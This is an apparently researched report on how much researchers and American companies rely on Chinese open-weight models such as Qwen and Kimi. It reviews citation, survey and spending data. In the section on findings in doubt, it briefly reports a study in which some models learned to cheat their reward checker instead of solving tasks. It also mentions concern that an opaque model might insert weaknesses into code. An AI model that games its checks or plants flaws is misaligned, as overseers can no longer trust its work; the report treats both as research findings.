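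Researchers outside China have recently begun to rely on Chinese models, but much less than the worldwide totals suggest. Those who chose an open-weight model were still twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese one.

The middle group is hard to classify. An author with a Chinese name at Stanford is as much a Western user as anyone else there, but the group probably also includes many authors in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore. Dunivin uses names only as a rough sign of a possible connection to a Chinese linguistic or cultural setting, and the name classifier makes mistakes. Averaging this group with the group that has no link to China, weighted by size, gives an estimate of about 10% for all papers from outside China.

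Dunivin estimated these percentages with a statistical model that holds the mix of research fields constant, since otherwise the gap between the groups would partly reflect the fields in which Chinese researchers publish. The model also assumes that the gap, measured in odds, stayed the same from 2023 to 2026. The rise from 0.3% to 9.2% among researchers outside China therefore partly reflects the worldwide trend, because the model did not estimate their use separately for each year.

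The papers with no link to China include some by researchers in India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, so they aren't all Western. American papers probably make up a large part of the group, since *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson, 2026) found that the United States and China dominated the adoption of AI models in science up to 2024. For research on language technology, the counts by country in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) imply that the United States and Europe produced about two thirds of the papers from outside China between 2023 and mid-2026. If the proportion is similar in other fields, the 10% mostly describes Western researchers, but it could hide large differences between countries such as Germany and India.

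*The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, also suggests that American researchers use open models heavily. In its sample of papers that used them, 64% had authors at American organisations and 38% had authors at Chinese ones. These percentages cover open models from all countries, and most of the sampled papers are in English, so they can't show how much Americans use Qwen.

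### The missing countries

The country data are the weakest part of Dunivin's estimate. Dunivin took authors' institutions from OpenAlex, a database that often lists no institution for recent papers. Dunivin found a country for 77% of all single-family papers but only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

The comparison leaves out papers without a country, which makes Chinese models look rarer than they are. In Dunivin's full count, about 27% of single-family papers in 2026 used Chinese open-weight models. The average of the three groups' estimates, weighted by group size, is 17%.

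The effect on the estimate for researchers outside China depends on who wrote the missing papers. If papers using Chinese models were equally likely to lack a country wherever they came from, the true share in the group with no link to China would be about 15% instead of 9%, and Chinese models would account for nearly half of that group's open-model use. If nearly all the missing papers came from China, the share would stay at about 9%.

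There is some evidence for each possibility. In 2026 OpenAlex listed a country for 63% of papers with a Chinese-named first or last author and 77% of other papers, a gap that did not exist in earlier years. This suggests that many of the papers without a country are Chinese. But among the other papers, the country was also missing more often for those that used open-weight models (33%) than for those that used closed ones (19%). The true figure for this group is therefore probably above 9%, but it seems unlikely to be much above 15%.

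The gap is bigger for multi-family papers, which Dunivin did not split by country. They made up 64% of the papers in 2026, and 62% of them used Qwen. Among single-family papers with known countries that year, 39% had some link to China. If the same share of multi-family papers had such a link, and all of those used Qwen, then at least 38% of the multi-family papers with no link to China must also have used it. If half of all multi-family papers had a link to China, that minimum would be 24%.

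The actual figure is probably well above these minimums, since many Chinese papers don't use Qwen. Researchers outside China therefore include Qwen in their comparisons much more often than they choose it as their only model. They use it as a standard point of reference, which is a weaker reliance than building on it. A reviewer may ask why a comparison leaves out the most widely used open-weight family, but the experiment does not depend on that family.

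### Language technology

An average across all of science can hide fields that rely heavily on Chinese models. Dunivin does not report shares for each field, but the results hint at such differences. Papers from Chinese institutions had 2.9 times the odds of using an open-weight model before adjusting for field and 2.1 times the odds after, which means that Chinese researchers publish more in fields where open-weight models are common anyway.

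Language technology has the best data of any single field. Dong and colleagues recorded every model used in 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. At the three main conferences, the share of papers using at least one open-weight model rose from 23% in 2023 to 88% in 2026. Over those years combined, open-weight models appeared in 56% of American papers, 51% of British, 43% of German and 34% of French ones, compared with 68% of Chinese papers.

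Those national figures do not separate Qwen from Llama, because Dong and colleagues give counts by developer only for the whole world and the whole period. Of the 22,883 papers that used an open-weight model, 66% used one from Meta, 38% one from Alibaba, 23% one from Mistral, 19% one from Google and 17% one from DeepSeek. These totals include all the papers from 2023 and 2024, when Llama was the usual choice, so they do not contradict Dunivin's finding that Qwen is ahead and are a poor guide to what a doctoral student starting a project now would pick.

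The counts by size are more informative about substitutes. The most popular sizes by far were 7 and 8 billion parameters, where the leading models were from Mistral and Meta. At 14 and 32 billion, the two most-used families were both generations of Qwen. About 2,000 papers used each of those sizes, compared with more than 12,000 for 7 billion, so this is a minority of the field's work. But a researcher whose hardware suits a medium-sized model has had less reason to look beyond Qwen than one who needs a small model.

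Dong and colleagues used Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, to extract the names of the models from the papers. To check the results, they repeated the extraction with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the two sets of results matched 96.7% of the time. For this task, a Western open-weight model could evidently replace a Chinese one of similar size. Many single-family papers in medicine and the social sciences use models for comparable tasks, such as extracting facts from documents.

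### Machine learning, interpretability and AI safety

One rough count for the large machine-learning conferences comes from WIRED, which analysed more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). More than 60 papers from American authors involved Qwen models, and Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions.

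Sixty papers out of 5,000 is a little over 1%. That figure isn't comparable with Dunivin's much higher shares, because many NeurIPS papers have nothing to do with language models and the 5,000 come from every country. The more useful result is that reliance ran in both directions. At that point, Chinese researchers were apparently building on an American model family at least as often as Americans were building on Qwen.

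Heavy reliance on Qwen seems most likely in research on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, often in mathematics, and receives a reward for correct answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reviews earlier work of this kind on the Qwen2.5 models and cites eleven studies from 2025 alone. The review shows that many groups chose Qwen, but not how many chose other models, because it covers only work on Qwen2.5.

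More recent papers follow the same pattern. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (October 2026) studies a general question about how to adjust a model's weights during training. Its language-model experiments use Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. *CircuitLens* (September 2026) uses activity inside a model to choose which problems to train it on. All its experiments use Qwen2.5-Math, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and it lists the lack of tests on other model designs as a limitation.

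Both studies required models that came in more than one size and had weights that could be retrained, and Qwen met both requirements. Neither study's question was about China or Qwen in particular. Both used Qwen2.5 models, which were about two years old by then, so researchers in this field may depend more on models they already have than on Alibaba's next releases.

A few examples can't establish what percentage of reinforcement-learning papers use Chinese models, and it would be easy to find others that use Llama or OLMo. A proper estimate would need a random sample of papers from the field, with the models and the authors' countries recorded for each. The same is true of interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and of AI safety research. *CircuitLens* is partly an interpretability paper, but the evidence on how common Qwen is in either field consists of such examples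 and researchers' impressions.

Lambert gave one such impression in his Harvard lecture for a course on AI safety. His list of important open-weight models for research begins with Meta's OPT in 2022 and continues with three generations of Llama. From September 2024 on, it contains only Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. He lists fully open models separately, including Ai2's OLMo and the older Pythia models, which came in many sizes so that researchers could study the effects of scale. The list covers research in general rather than safety research, and it records which models Lambert thinks became standard without measuring how many people use them. Llama still appeared in 41% of multi-family papers in 2026, so many researchers were still using it.

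## How reliance on Qwen has affected research findings

When most groups in a field test their methods on one model family, they can mistake a peculiarity of that family for a general result. This has happened in research on reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning. Several training methods that seemed to need little or no correct feedback worked well on Qwen2.5 but poorly or not at all on Llama and OLMo. Researchers still disagree about the reason, partly because Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data.

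Qwen's dominance is clearest in research on errors in the automatic checkers that supply rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 such studies. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, some alongside other model families. A review of one topic can't represent all of reinforcement learning, but the count is consistent with the examples in the previous section.

### Training on random rewards

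The usual algorithm for this kind of training, GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times. It then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards are unrelated to the quality of the answers, the model shouldn't improve.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen improved even when the rewards used to train it were spurious. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics, on the same problems under different reward rules, then tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The model had solved 49.4% of them before this training.

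| Reward rule | Answers that earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that matched the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any with a final answer in a box | 13.8 |

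Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters as much gain as correct ones. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, and the OLMo models made large gains only with correct rewards. Lambert and others at Ai2, which makes OLMo, worked on the study, but two other teams found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama on MATH-500.

### Habits the model already had

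Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before any reinforcement learning, 65% of its answers included code, although the model couldn't run it and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the answers without code. Training raised the share with code above 90%, even with random rewards.

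The researchers could get much of the same improvement without training. Making the untrained Qwen model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 22 points. The random rewards may therefore have taught Qwen nothing new and only made it use code, a method that already worked well for it, more often. Code can't be the whole explanation, though, because rewarding incorrect answers worked as well as before on MATH-500 even when the researchers withheld rewards from answers that contained Python. Rewarding answers for their format stopped helping under that restriction.

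The proposed explanation for why random rewards strengthen a model's habits is clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability, often to 20% above or below its previous value. Without clipping, the random pushes up and down should cancel out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gives the example of a token with a probability of 85%. Its upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible to reach, so clipping can block only downward pushes. Over many rounds, random rewards make tokens that were already likely even more likely.

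In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. In their February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the main explanation and say that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

### Memorised problems

The rival explanation is contamination, meaning a benchmark's problems were in the training data and the model can recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, mostly by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested for this by giving each model the first 60% of a problem and checking whether it could write the rest word for word.

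| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This strongly suggests that it had seen the problems before. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, before the last two benchmarks in the table existed, and it could not complete any of the problems from those benchmarks.

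The same researchers then randomly generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5-step and 10-step ones. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, while rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined performance. The researchers concluded that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than Qwen's mathematical ability.

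That conclusion goes a little too far, because the new problems are also a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500. They are pure arithmetic with long decimal answers, and the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses because the model almost never got an answer exactly right. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with these, even if it had nothing to do with memorization.

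### Contamination or habit

The two explanations predict different results on problems the model has never seen. If random rewards only help the model recall answers, the gain should vanish, but if they encourage a useful habit, the model should still improve.

Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, support contamination as the explanation. On the 2024 problems, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, while correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, the rewards other than correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

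*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effect of random rewards depends on whether the model is already good at the task. The study used logic puzzles that neither Qwen nor Llama could complete from a truncated version. On one set, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama 3.1 8B from 60.4% to 69.2%. On harder puzzles, random rewards mostly failed for both. The gains on the first set are good evidence that the effect can occur without contamination. The Llama result is weaker evidence, however, because rewarding any answer in the right format raised its score almost as much, to 68.8%, so Llama may only have learned how to present its answers.

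The format of the test prompts probably also explains part of Qwen's gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with Qwen's official figures and with standardised tests. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when properly tested. *Reasoning or Memorization?* likewise found that the official chat format sharply lowered the scores of Qwen's base models. Training that only familiarises a model with the test format will then look like better reasoning.

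Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both main explanations, clipping and contamination, for why random rewards improve Qwen in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen often improved more with clipping switched off. They also got gains from random rewards on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama and R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so this result can't rule out contamination. Their other example outside the Qwen2.5-Math series, QwQ-32B, is also an Alibaba model.

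The random-reward result is inconsistent. When Oertell, Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the score rose in one run and fell in another that differed only in its random starting point. Two other algorithms, which lack GRPO's bias, left the score unchanged. The 21.4-point gain is therefore a poor estimate of the usual effect of random rewards.

The most direct evidence for memory comes from the model's internal activity. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) copied this activity, layer by layer, from a Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on bad rewards into the same model without that training. They found a group of middle layers that seem to trigger the recall of stored answers. They could raise or lower the model's scores on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons there. They found nothing similar in Llama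 or OLMo 2. But they counted a problem as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they set out to show. One of their two main benchmarks was Minerva Math, where the truncation test had found almost no memorised problems.

There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised much of MATH-500. It is less clear how much of Qwen2.5's gain on the benchmark comes from memorisation, and Gupta and Joshi still listed the cause as an open question in October 2026. Contamination, habit and low starting scores could all have contributed. Under any of these explanations, a higher MATH-500 score for Qwen2.5 is weak evidence that a new training method improves reasoning.

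### Which findings are in doubt

The doubts mainly concern claims that models can learn to reason with little or no correct feedback. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods, one that trains the model on its own majority answers to the test questions and one that trains it on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen but often brought no gain on other model families. There is much less doubt about ordinary training with correct rewards, which gave the best results for both Qwen and Llama in experiments by Wu and colleagues, including on puzzles where random rewards failed.

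Findings about reward errors also depend on the model family. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 after the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B's performance collapsed when they reversed 30%. Someone who had tested only Qwen might conclude that reward errors do little harm.

Relying on a single model family can mislead researchers in ways besides contamination. In another study in the same review, researchers trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which showed a model cheating its checker. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating and stopped solving the actual tasks. The others, including Llama 3.1 8B, cheated little or not at all. Safety researchers might therefore overestimate how easily this behaviour spreads if they used only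 Qwen, or miss it if they used only Llama.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* warned as early as March 2025 that Qwen2.5's base models might not represent base models in general, because they already followed instructions and reflected on their answers. Researchers have kept using them anyway, as the two papers from autumn 2026 in the previous section show.

### What other families make possible

Any second family of open-weight models lets researchers check whether a result is specific to Qwen. Llama served this purpose in most of the studies above, although Meta doesn't disclose its training data either. Researchers who only need a cross-check can therefore use existing Western models. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends training with random rewards as a control. If a new method does no better than random rewards on the same model, its gains are weak evidence that the method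 works.

Replacing Qwen as the main model for experiments is harder. In tests by Wu and colleagues, training with correct rewards added 30.2 points to Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 but only 6.1 to Llama 3.1 8B's. Differences between two training methods are easier to detect on a model that responds strongly to training. This gives researchers a practical reason to prefer Qwen, even if part of its response comes from memorization or formatting. A substitute would also have to respond well to training, and a good score before training doesn't guarantee that.

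Researchers can use a cross-check to find that Qwen is unusual, but they need its training data to find out why. The truncation test provides only indirect evidence of contamination. A model that completes a problem word for word has almost certainly seen it, but one that fails may still have learned the solution from a paraphrase. Even Yan and colleagues, two of whom work at Alibaba, inferred contamination from the model's behaviour rather than by searching its training data.

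With a fully open model, anyone can search the training data for a benchmark's problems and solutions. Researchers with enough computing power can also remove them, retrain the model and see whether the effect disappears. Ai2 designed its latest model family with this use in mind. *Olmo 3* (2025) offers a starting point for reinforcement-learning experiments, with problems that Ai2 checked against the model's known earlier training data. Searches can miss paraphrases and translations, but they are much more reliable than guesses about undisclosed data.

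Relying on one Western model family would cause the same problem. Given the first 80% of each problem's text, Llama 3.1 8B could complete 17.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 5% of LiveMathBench problems, so Meta's training data may have included some MATH-500 problems too. If researchers all moved from Qwen to Gemma or Muse Spark Open, the new model's memorised problems and habits would shape the literature instead. If they all moved to OLMo, they could check its training data for contamination, but they would still be studying one model's habits.

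Model families from different developers also aren't always independent. Ai2 used Qwen models to write some of the example answers for OLMo 3's later training and to grade others. A result that appears in both Qwen and OLMo 3 might therefore come from Qwen in both cases, although researchers can look for the connection in OLMo's case.

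## How many startups and small companies build on Chinese models

Companies rarely publish which models they use, so no count of companies is as thorough as Dunivin's count of papers. One investor's estimate worked out at 16 to 24% of American startups using Chinese models. The most repeated figure, 80%, is a misreading of that estimate. Use has grown since then. By late 2026, perhaps 20 to 40% of American startups that make AI products had a Chinese open-weight model in at least one product. Among all American businesses that pay for AI, the share is probably between 3% and 12%. There is very little evidence about European companies.

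### The 80% claim

In 2025, The Economist published an estimate by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), that many people took to mean 80% of all startups used Chinese models. Casado then explained that the 80% applied only to startups running open models, which were 20 to 30% of those that pitched to a16z. Therefore, 16 to 24% of the startups that pitched to the firm used Chinese models.

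The uncorrected version has since appeared in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper published in March 2026 by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper calls the figure a "rough estimate" by one partner at the firm, but applies it to all US startups. It also says these startups use Chinese base models to develop derivatives, which is a stronger claim than saying they use a Chinese model without modifying it.

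By July, the 80% figure was being cited without mention of the investor it came from. In *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton wrote that "one report" put the share of US startups building applications on Chinese models at nearly 80%. The headline of Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* also applies the figure too broadly. *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, correctly applies it only to open-source AI startups that pitch to a16z.

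The corrected estimate is still only one investor's impression. Casado gave no count of companies, and startups that pitch to a16z are looking for large investments, often to build AI products, so the estimate doesn't cover businesses such as a family firm that wants help with its invoices. It is also more than a year old, and Chinese models have improved a great deal since then.

### The Little Tech Association's survey

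A higher figure comes from the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group that wrote to the Trump administration on 22 July 2026 to oppose a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models. According to 虎嗅网, nearly half the startups surveyed run their products directly on open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The article does not give the sample size or question wording, or link to a survey. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* describes the association's letters but does not mention a survey.

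According to Huxiu (虎嗅网), 179 founders and companies signed the letter. If the association surveyed all of them, "nearly half" would mean fewer than 90 companies, but it may have surveyed only a few members or a different group. Some signatories aren't startups, including Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and the Swiss privacy company Proton.

Startups that would suffer from a ban had the most reason to join the campaign to keep access to Chinese models, so even a well-run survey of its signatories would overstate use among startups in general. If the signatories were the respondents, more than half of them were building on something else. "Nearly half" is therefore more useful as a rough upper limit than as an estimate.

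### What larger companies use

The best recent survey covers much bigger companies. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, commissioned the pollster Morning Consult to survey about 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. Together they were responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). That averages about $10 million each, so few of them can have worked at ten-person companies.

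In Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the report based on this survey, open models accounted for 19% of the tokens companies used but only 4% of their spending. Price explains nearly all of the difference. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of tokens would cost 4.2% of the total. Open models' share of tokens had risen from 11% a year earlier, while their share of spending had fallen from 6%.

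Chinese models accounted for 89% of spending on open models, which works out to about 3.6% of spending on all models. Kimi had 61% of open-model spending, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11% and Qwen 3%, while Llama, the most popular American open model, had 7%. If Chinese open models cost the same per token as other open models, they handled about 17% of all tokens.

Qwen's share in the spending data is only 3%, despite its very large lead in downloads. A company that runs a small Qwen model on its own machines doesn't pay for tokens, while most Kimi users have to pay a provider to run it. Spending data therefore miss much of the use that download counts reflect, especially for the smallest models.

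Few companies adapt the models they use. In Menlo's data, 10% of AI developers trained a model further in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of them relied on an outside partner. Even if all of them had started from a Chinese model, only 10% of developers would have made a derivative of one. Startups may train models further more often than Menlo's respondents do, but Luong's version of the 80% claim is hard to reconcile with such a low figure.

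Menlo has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and it estimated the market's overall size itself. Its previous report, Menlo Ventures (2025), left inference hosts such as Fireworks out of its spending total. If Menlo did the same in 2026, its dollar totals exclude some of what companies pay to rent open models. But the 4% share fits the token data closely, so it probably includes those payments.

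### What smaller companies pay for

Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and expense software, tracks its American customers' spending on model-serving platforms. These platforms give customers access to hundreds of models, including Chinese ones. In June 2026, 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI paid for one of these platforms, up from 4.5% in January, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The share rose to 6.1% in July, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026).

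Ramp calls this an imperfect proxy for the use of open and Chinese models. It can overstate the use of Chinese models, because a company may use such a platform only for Llama or even for closed models. It also misses companies that download the weights for free, those that buy a finished product with a Chinese model inside, and probably those that rent a Chinese model through a general cloud account.

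The companies that use these platforms are unusually heavy users of AI. In June their median spending was $248 per employee, about 23 times the median for all businesses that paid for AI. Their bills are large despite cheap tokens, perhaps because they use the savings to do more with AI.

Most of them also pay for closed models. Ramp found that 93.2% paid Anthropic, 85.8% paid OpenAI, and 96.4% paid at least one of the two. A company that already has an account with a closed supplier can move some work there quickly if it loses a Chinese model. But it may not be able to afford the move, since price is often the reason it chose the Chinese model.

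### The 46% share of American tokens

Another widely quoted figure is that Chinese models handle up to 46% of American companies' tokens. It comes from a July 2026 CNBC report and covers only tokens on OpenRouter. According to Quartz's (2026) account of the report, the Chinese models' share there was above 30% in every week from 8 February, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

Some later versions of the 46% figure leave out OpenRouter, just as some versions of the 80% claim leave out the condition about open models. CNBC's original wording, which Human Progress quotes, limits the figure to tokens that US companies used through OpenRouter. The summary at the top of 虎嗅网's article gives 46% as the peak share of all American token use, although the article itself has the correct version.

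The 46% was out of date within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported 57% for one week in July, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) reported a record 58% by mid-July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites roughly 60% from Bloomberg and 63% from GuruFocus for the first week of July. A 63% share in early July conflicts with a record of 58% in mid-July, so at least one of these figures must have been calculated differently, but all four are well above half.

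The OpenRouter share is much higher than any in Menlo's survey, mainly because it covers only companies that use OpenRouter. Ramp's data suggest such companies are a small minority. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* also notes that OpenRouter's users skew towards independent developers. Menlo found that agents generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, so the share mostly reflects which models companies choose for long automated jobs, where a low token price saves the most money.

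### Why the answers differ

| Source | Group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casado, corrected | Startups that pitched to a16z, 2025 | Startups using a Chinese open model | 16–24% |
| Little Tech Association, via 虎嗅网 | Unknown number of startups, July 2026 | Startups with products running on Chinese open models | Nearly half |
| Nolan, from Ramp's data | US businesses that pay for AI, July 2026 | Businesses paying for a model-serving platform | 6.1% |
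| Menlo Ventures and 岳 | About 400 US decision-makers, September 2026 | Chinese open models' share of model spending | About 3.6% |
| Quartz, from CNBC | US companies on OpenRouter, February to early July 2026 | Chinese models' share of tokens | Over 30%, peak 46% |

Venture-backed AI startups have more reason than other companies to use open models. Their products call a model thousands of times a day, so their profitability can depend on token prices. They also employ people who can compare models and switch between them. An investor who mostly meets such companies will get the impression that everyone uses open models. For example, Alex Brunicki of the venture firm Backed VC told Nolan that many companies were fine-tuning open models for particular industries, but this practice is far from typical among Menlo's respondents.

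A large company is more likely than a small one to buy a finished assistant or coding tool, and its lawyers and security staff may have to approve any new supplier. The company may use a Chinese model for one high-volume task and a closed model for everything else. Chinese models would then account for a noticeable share of its tokens but a very small share of its spending.

The figures also count different things. A startup that uses a small Qwen model to sort incoming email and Claude for all its other work counts as one full user in Casado's estimate but barely registers in Menlo's spending data. Neither figure is wrong, but only Casado's bears on the number of companies, and neither measures how many of them would struggle to replace the model.

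### What companies have built

The best-documented product is Composer 2, a coding model from Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor. It is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor has acknowledged using under a licensed partnership, according to Quartz. 观察者网 reports that Cursor trained the Chinese open model further with reinforcement learning, while the American host Fireworks supplied the computing service that ran the model during training.

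Composer 2 is a derivative of a Chinese base model, which Cursor trained further. To replace the base model, Cursor would have to choose another large one and repeat that training, although it could presumably reuse many of its training problems and much of its software.

Airbnb depends much less on Qwen. Its customer service agent also uses OpenAI's models, and the company works with 13 models in all, according to CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. Still, its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that Airbnb was "relying a lot" on Qwen for the agent, The Information reported. He explained that faster and cheaper models suited many queries better than OpenAI's latest ones.

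Airbnb built this system to combine Qwen with other models, so Cotton's letter is only partly right to call it a "Qwen-powered chatbot". Sinolytics reports that Airbnb later told CNBC that its AI work runs mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese open-weight models is "limited". The company may have reduced its use of Qwen after Chesky's remark, or it may have played it down once Congress took an interest. Either way, Airbnb could probably replace Qwen more easily than Cursor could replace Kimi.

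Other companies fall between these two. Pinterest fine-tunes Qwen on its own data for shopping assistants and chatbots, and runs its AI tools in its own cloud infrastructure. *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that, according to Pinterest's chief executive, open models cost less than 8% of what comparable closed ones would. Fortune reports that DoorDash gives "lower-level" coding work to Kimi. DoorDash doesn't appear to have adapted the model.

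Nolan describes two makers of legal software that built their own models on Chinese ones. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen into a system called Snowdon, then built its document-review model, Thomson-1, on Snowdon. The legal startup Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3 and said Tenet beat both the original Kimi and leading closed American models on complex legal tasks.

Thomson Reuters previously used Claude for the document reviews, and Harvey used to customise closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Since both companies had managed without a Chinese model, losing one would probably raise their costs or worsen their results rather than end the product. But neither company is small. The startup Lindy may be closer to the ten-person firm. It is one of many users for whom cheap Chinese models are good enough, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning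 to cheap Chinese models*.

Many startups that use Chinese models don't run the models themselves. They use paid hosts such as Featherless and OpenRouter, partly to keep their data in the United States, as WNYC reports. If a good Western model becomes available, these startups can often switch just by changing the model's name in their software and testing the results.

### Companies that can't use Chinese models

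Some companies avoid Chinese models even when they are cheap and good enough. Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* quotes Lambert's 2025 argument that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek, including companies that would run the model on their own premises. Because the training data are secret, nobody can rule out that a model has learned to insert weaknesses into the code it writes.

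Lambert gave no number, and he helps to make OLMo, which competes for these customers. But small suppliers do report the problem. Mark Barton, chief technology officer of the American firm OMNIUX, was considering Qwen but thought some clients might be uncomfortable with Chinese-made AI, even for specific tasks. He also worried about the US government's attitude to Chinese technology companies, according to The Daily Star's *Despite AI tensions, Chinese tech finds US buyers*. For a company with a few large customers, one client's objection may be enough to rule out a Chinese model.

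Consumers are also wary of Chinese models. In a June 2026 survey by the polling firm Public First, cited by Capelouto, 9% of American respondents trusted Chinese models and 52% trusted American ones. A company that sells to the public could reasonably fear bad publicity from using a Chinese model, even if it runs the model entirely on its own servers.

According to Cotton's letter, the Department of War already bars its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek. Cotton wants to add other Chinese models and extend the ban to contractors across the government. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, had predicted in The Wire China (2025) that limits on government use could eventually spread to businesses.

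Cotton writes that large defence contractors use Cursor's tools to build software for the department, so a contractor could follow a rule that names DeepSeek and still use a derivative of Kimi to write its code. Small suppliers with no staff to investigate their tools are probably even less likely to notice the Chinese model.

There is no good estimate of how many companies these concerns keep from using Chinese models, but some firms already get by with Western open models or closed ones. They are the most obvious first customers for a Western substitute, since they would not have to be persuaded to give up a Chinese model that works.

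### Undisclosed use

The named examples are probably a small part of the total. Capelouto had dozens of conversations with companies' chatbots, and almost all the chatbots refused to name the underlying model. Their behaviour was little help in identifying it. Hilton's chatbot often deflected political questions, especially about China, but the company said it ran on Anthropic's Claude. Kayak's chatbot turned out to use OpenAI's technology.

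One product may also use several models. A cheap model can route a customer's message, while a more advanced one writes the answer. The company that sells the product may mention only the advanced model. If the cheap one is Chinese, a business that buys the product may not know this and may report in a survey that it uses no Chinese AI.

Companies now have more reason not to disclose that they use Chinese models. Two House committees sent inquiries about the models to Airbnb and Anysphere, according to ArcaMax, and DoorDash received a letter later. Executives told Capelouto that such letters might discourage disclosure but were not stopping companies from using the models. If they are right, the number of public examples could fall while use continues to grow. Spending records are less affected because companies still have to pay the model's host, but these records rarely show which model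 a company used.

### A plausible range

For American startups that make AI products, Casado's corrected range of 16 to 24% is the best starting point, but it describes 2025. Ramp's share of businesses using model-serving platforms grew by about a third between January and July 2026, and the same growth in startups' use of Chinese models would raise Casado's range to 21 to 32%. Menlo's measure of open models' share of tokens grew by about 70% in the year to September, and that growth would raise the range to 27 to 41%. The estimate of 20 to 40% is based on these two adjusted ranges.

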